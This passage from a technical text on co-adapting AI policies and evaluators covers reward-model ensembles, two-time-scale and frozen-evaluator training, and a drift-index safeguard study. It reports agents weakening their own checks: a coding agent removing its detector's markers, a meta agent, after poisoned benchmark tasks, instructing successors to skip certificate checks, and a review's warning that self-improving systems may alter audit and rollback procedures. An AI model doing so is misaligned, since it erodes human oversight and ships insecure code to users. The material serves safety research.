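Like repeated verdicts from one judge, an ensemble therefore helps little against errors that its members share.

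Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. Optimising the average score of up to four models was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. Ensembles did much better when each model had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round, ensembles using either the average or the lowest of their models' scores came close to the best method, training one reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but they required keeping several models in memory.

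These reward models all started from the same base model, so they may share some errors, although the experiment didn't measure this. They also learned from correct labels. In a loop that generates its own labels, every member of the ensemble could learn from the same wrong label.

The toy example has an extreme version of this problem. If we replace its judge with five judges and average their scores, each judge still shifts toward whatever the writer does more of. Until one judge's weight reaches 0 or 1, the average weight therefore moves exactly as a single judge's would. The ensemble changes the starting weight, but it doesn't stop the writer and judges from moving to the bad corner.

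### Slowing or freezing one system

In two-time-scale training, one system learns much faster than the other, so that it nearly settles before the slower one has moved far. This can stop the two from overcorrecting. Let y be the amount by which a writer pads its texts, and x the strength of a judge's penalty for padding. Negative values mean that the texts are too short and that the judge rewards length. Suppose that

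xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − εxₜ

where ε is the writer's speed. With ε = 1, the writer overreacts to each change in the penalty, and the swings between long and short texts grow by about 22% per round. With ε = 0.1, they shrink by about 23% per round. The loop settles for any ε below 0.5, but it can also be too slow. With ε = 0.01, about 98% of the remaining error survives each round.

The slower writer helps here because the judge's response opposes the writer's error and half of any old penalty fades each round. The undamped xy game has no such fading, so unequal speeds didn't help there.

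When the two systems reinforce each other's errors, a lower speed only delays the outcome or changes which outcome they reach. Suppose the toy writer starts at s = 0.60, a clear lean toward style, and the judge at w = 0.48, a slight lean toward quality. At equal speeds, both reach the bad corner in 14 steps. If the judge learns 100 times more slowly, the writer has time to follow the judge's lean. It reaches full quality after 118 steps, and the judge then gradually follows it to the good corner. Making the judge k times slower gives its initial lean √k times as much influence on the outcome, or 10 times as much here. Slowing the judge would also increase the influence of an initial lean toward style, so it makes sense to slow down the system whose starting point is more trustworthy.

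Manheim warns that differences in speed can make exploitation worse, because older and slower agents remain vulnerable while others find new attacks. A writer that updates many times between updates of the judge has more time to find the judge's weaknesses.

Freezing the evaluator is the extreme case. A frozen evaluator can't drift, and its errors stay the same while people measure them, but it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. To track this decline, Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions grew more alike at first and then diverged again as the policy moved far from the original model. This happened fastest in the first round.

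Freezing one system can badly damage the other, as when *Cooper*'s policy collapsed under a frozen reward model. Freezing a proposer causes a different problem, as the theorem-proving solver soon ran out of useful practice. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses epochs to avoid a permanent freeze, but they work only if the test for choosing the next evaluator is sound.

### Limits on measured drift

Engineers can also measure how much a system's behaviour has changed and stop it when the change is too large. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAHOO* on a language model with 8 billion parameters that revised its own answers for up to 20 cycles. The model's parameters didn't change, and it improved only through instructions based on its earlier answers.

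Their drift index combines four measures of the difference between the current answer and the first one:

0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution

The last term compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The researchers chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift. Because the index always uses the first answer as its reference, it detects drift that builds up through many small changes, which comparing each cycle only with the previous one would miss.

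A run stops if the index passes the threshold, an answer meets none of its constraints, the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or quality has levelled off. The constraints include writing valid code and not inventing facts. The table shows average results for 63 tasks of each type.

| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
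| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Quality gains came with less drift in the first cycles than in later ones, so Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a limit of five to seven cycles could capture most of the benefit. On the truthfulness tasks, 91 of the 170 violations were invented facts and 48 were overconfident claims. Average drift on these tasks was well below the threshold, so checking the index alone would have missed much of what went wrong.

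One reason is that the index measures difference, whether or not it is harmful. A good correction can raise the index, and a model that was misaligned from the start can score close to zero. The measure of meaning also runs from 0 to 1 and gives two unrelated answers a value of about 0.5, so a complete change of subject would add only 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19 to the index if nothing else changed.

The experiment doesn't establish that the safeguards kept drift low, because the researchers never ran the same loop without them. The paper also reports two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled, 27.5% and 91.5%, so its claims about stability are uncertain. Only one model changed its answers, and Sahoo and colleagues leave for future work loops in which several systems improve together. In such a loop, each system could stay below its own threshold while their combined changes caused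 a failure, as with the three quantilisers.

### Limits that the loop can change

The penalty weight β, the fraction q and the drift threshold are settings in a program. If an agent can edit that program, a search that rewards higher scores can select edits that relax a limit. The coding agent that removed the markers its detector relied on made this kind of edit.

Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in an October 2026 review, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, that a system that revises its own methods of improvement may change its procedures for auditing and for undoing bad updates, which could make human oversight less effective. A change to the improvement method may also invalidate earlier safety tests, so people have to reassess the safeguards after each such change.

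The review describes an experiment in which Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno planted misleading tasks in the benchmark used by a *Hyperagents* system. The tasks involved servers with self-signed certificates, which fail the usual check that a program is talking to the right server. In response, the meta agent added a lasting instruction to skip the check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

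Here the loop weakened a safeguard because this helped it pass its tasks, and removing those tasks did not restore the safeguard. Developers can prevent agents in the loop from editing the code that enforces a limit, or the original model or data that the code refers to. They also need to check the instructions that each new agent inherits, because a limit on the size of an update may not catch a single harmful line.
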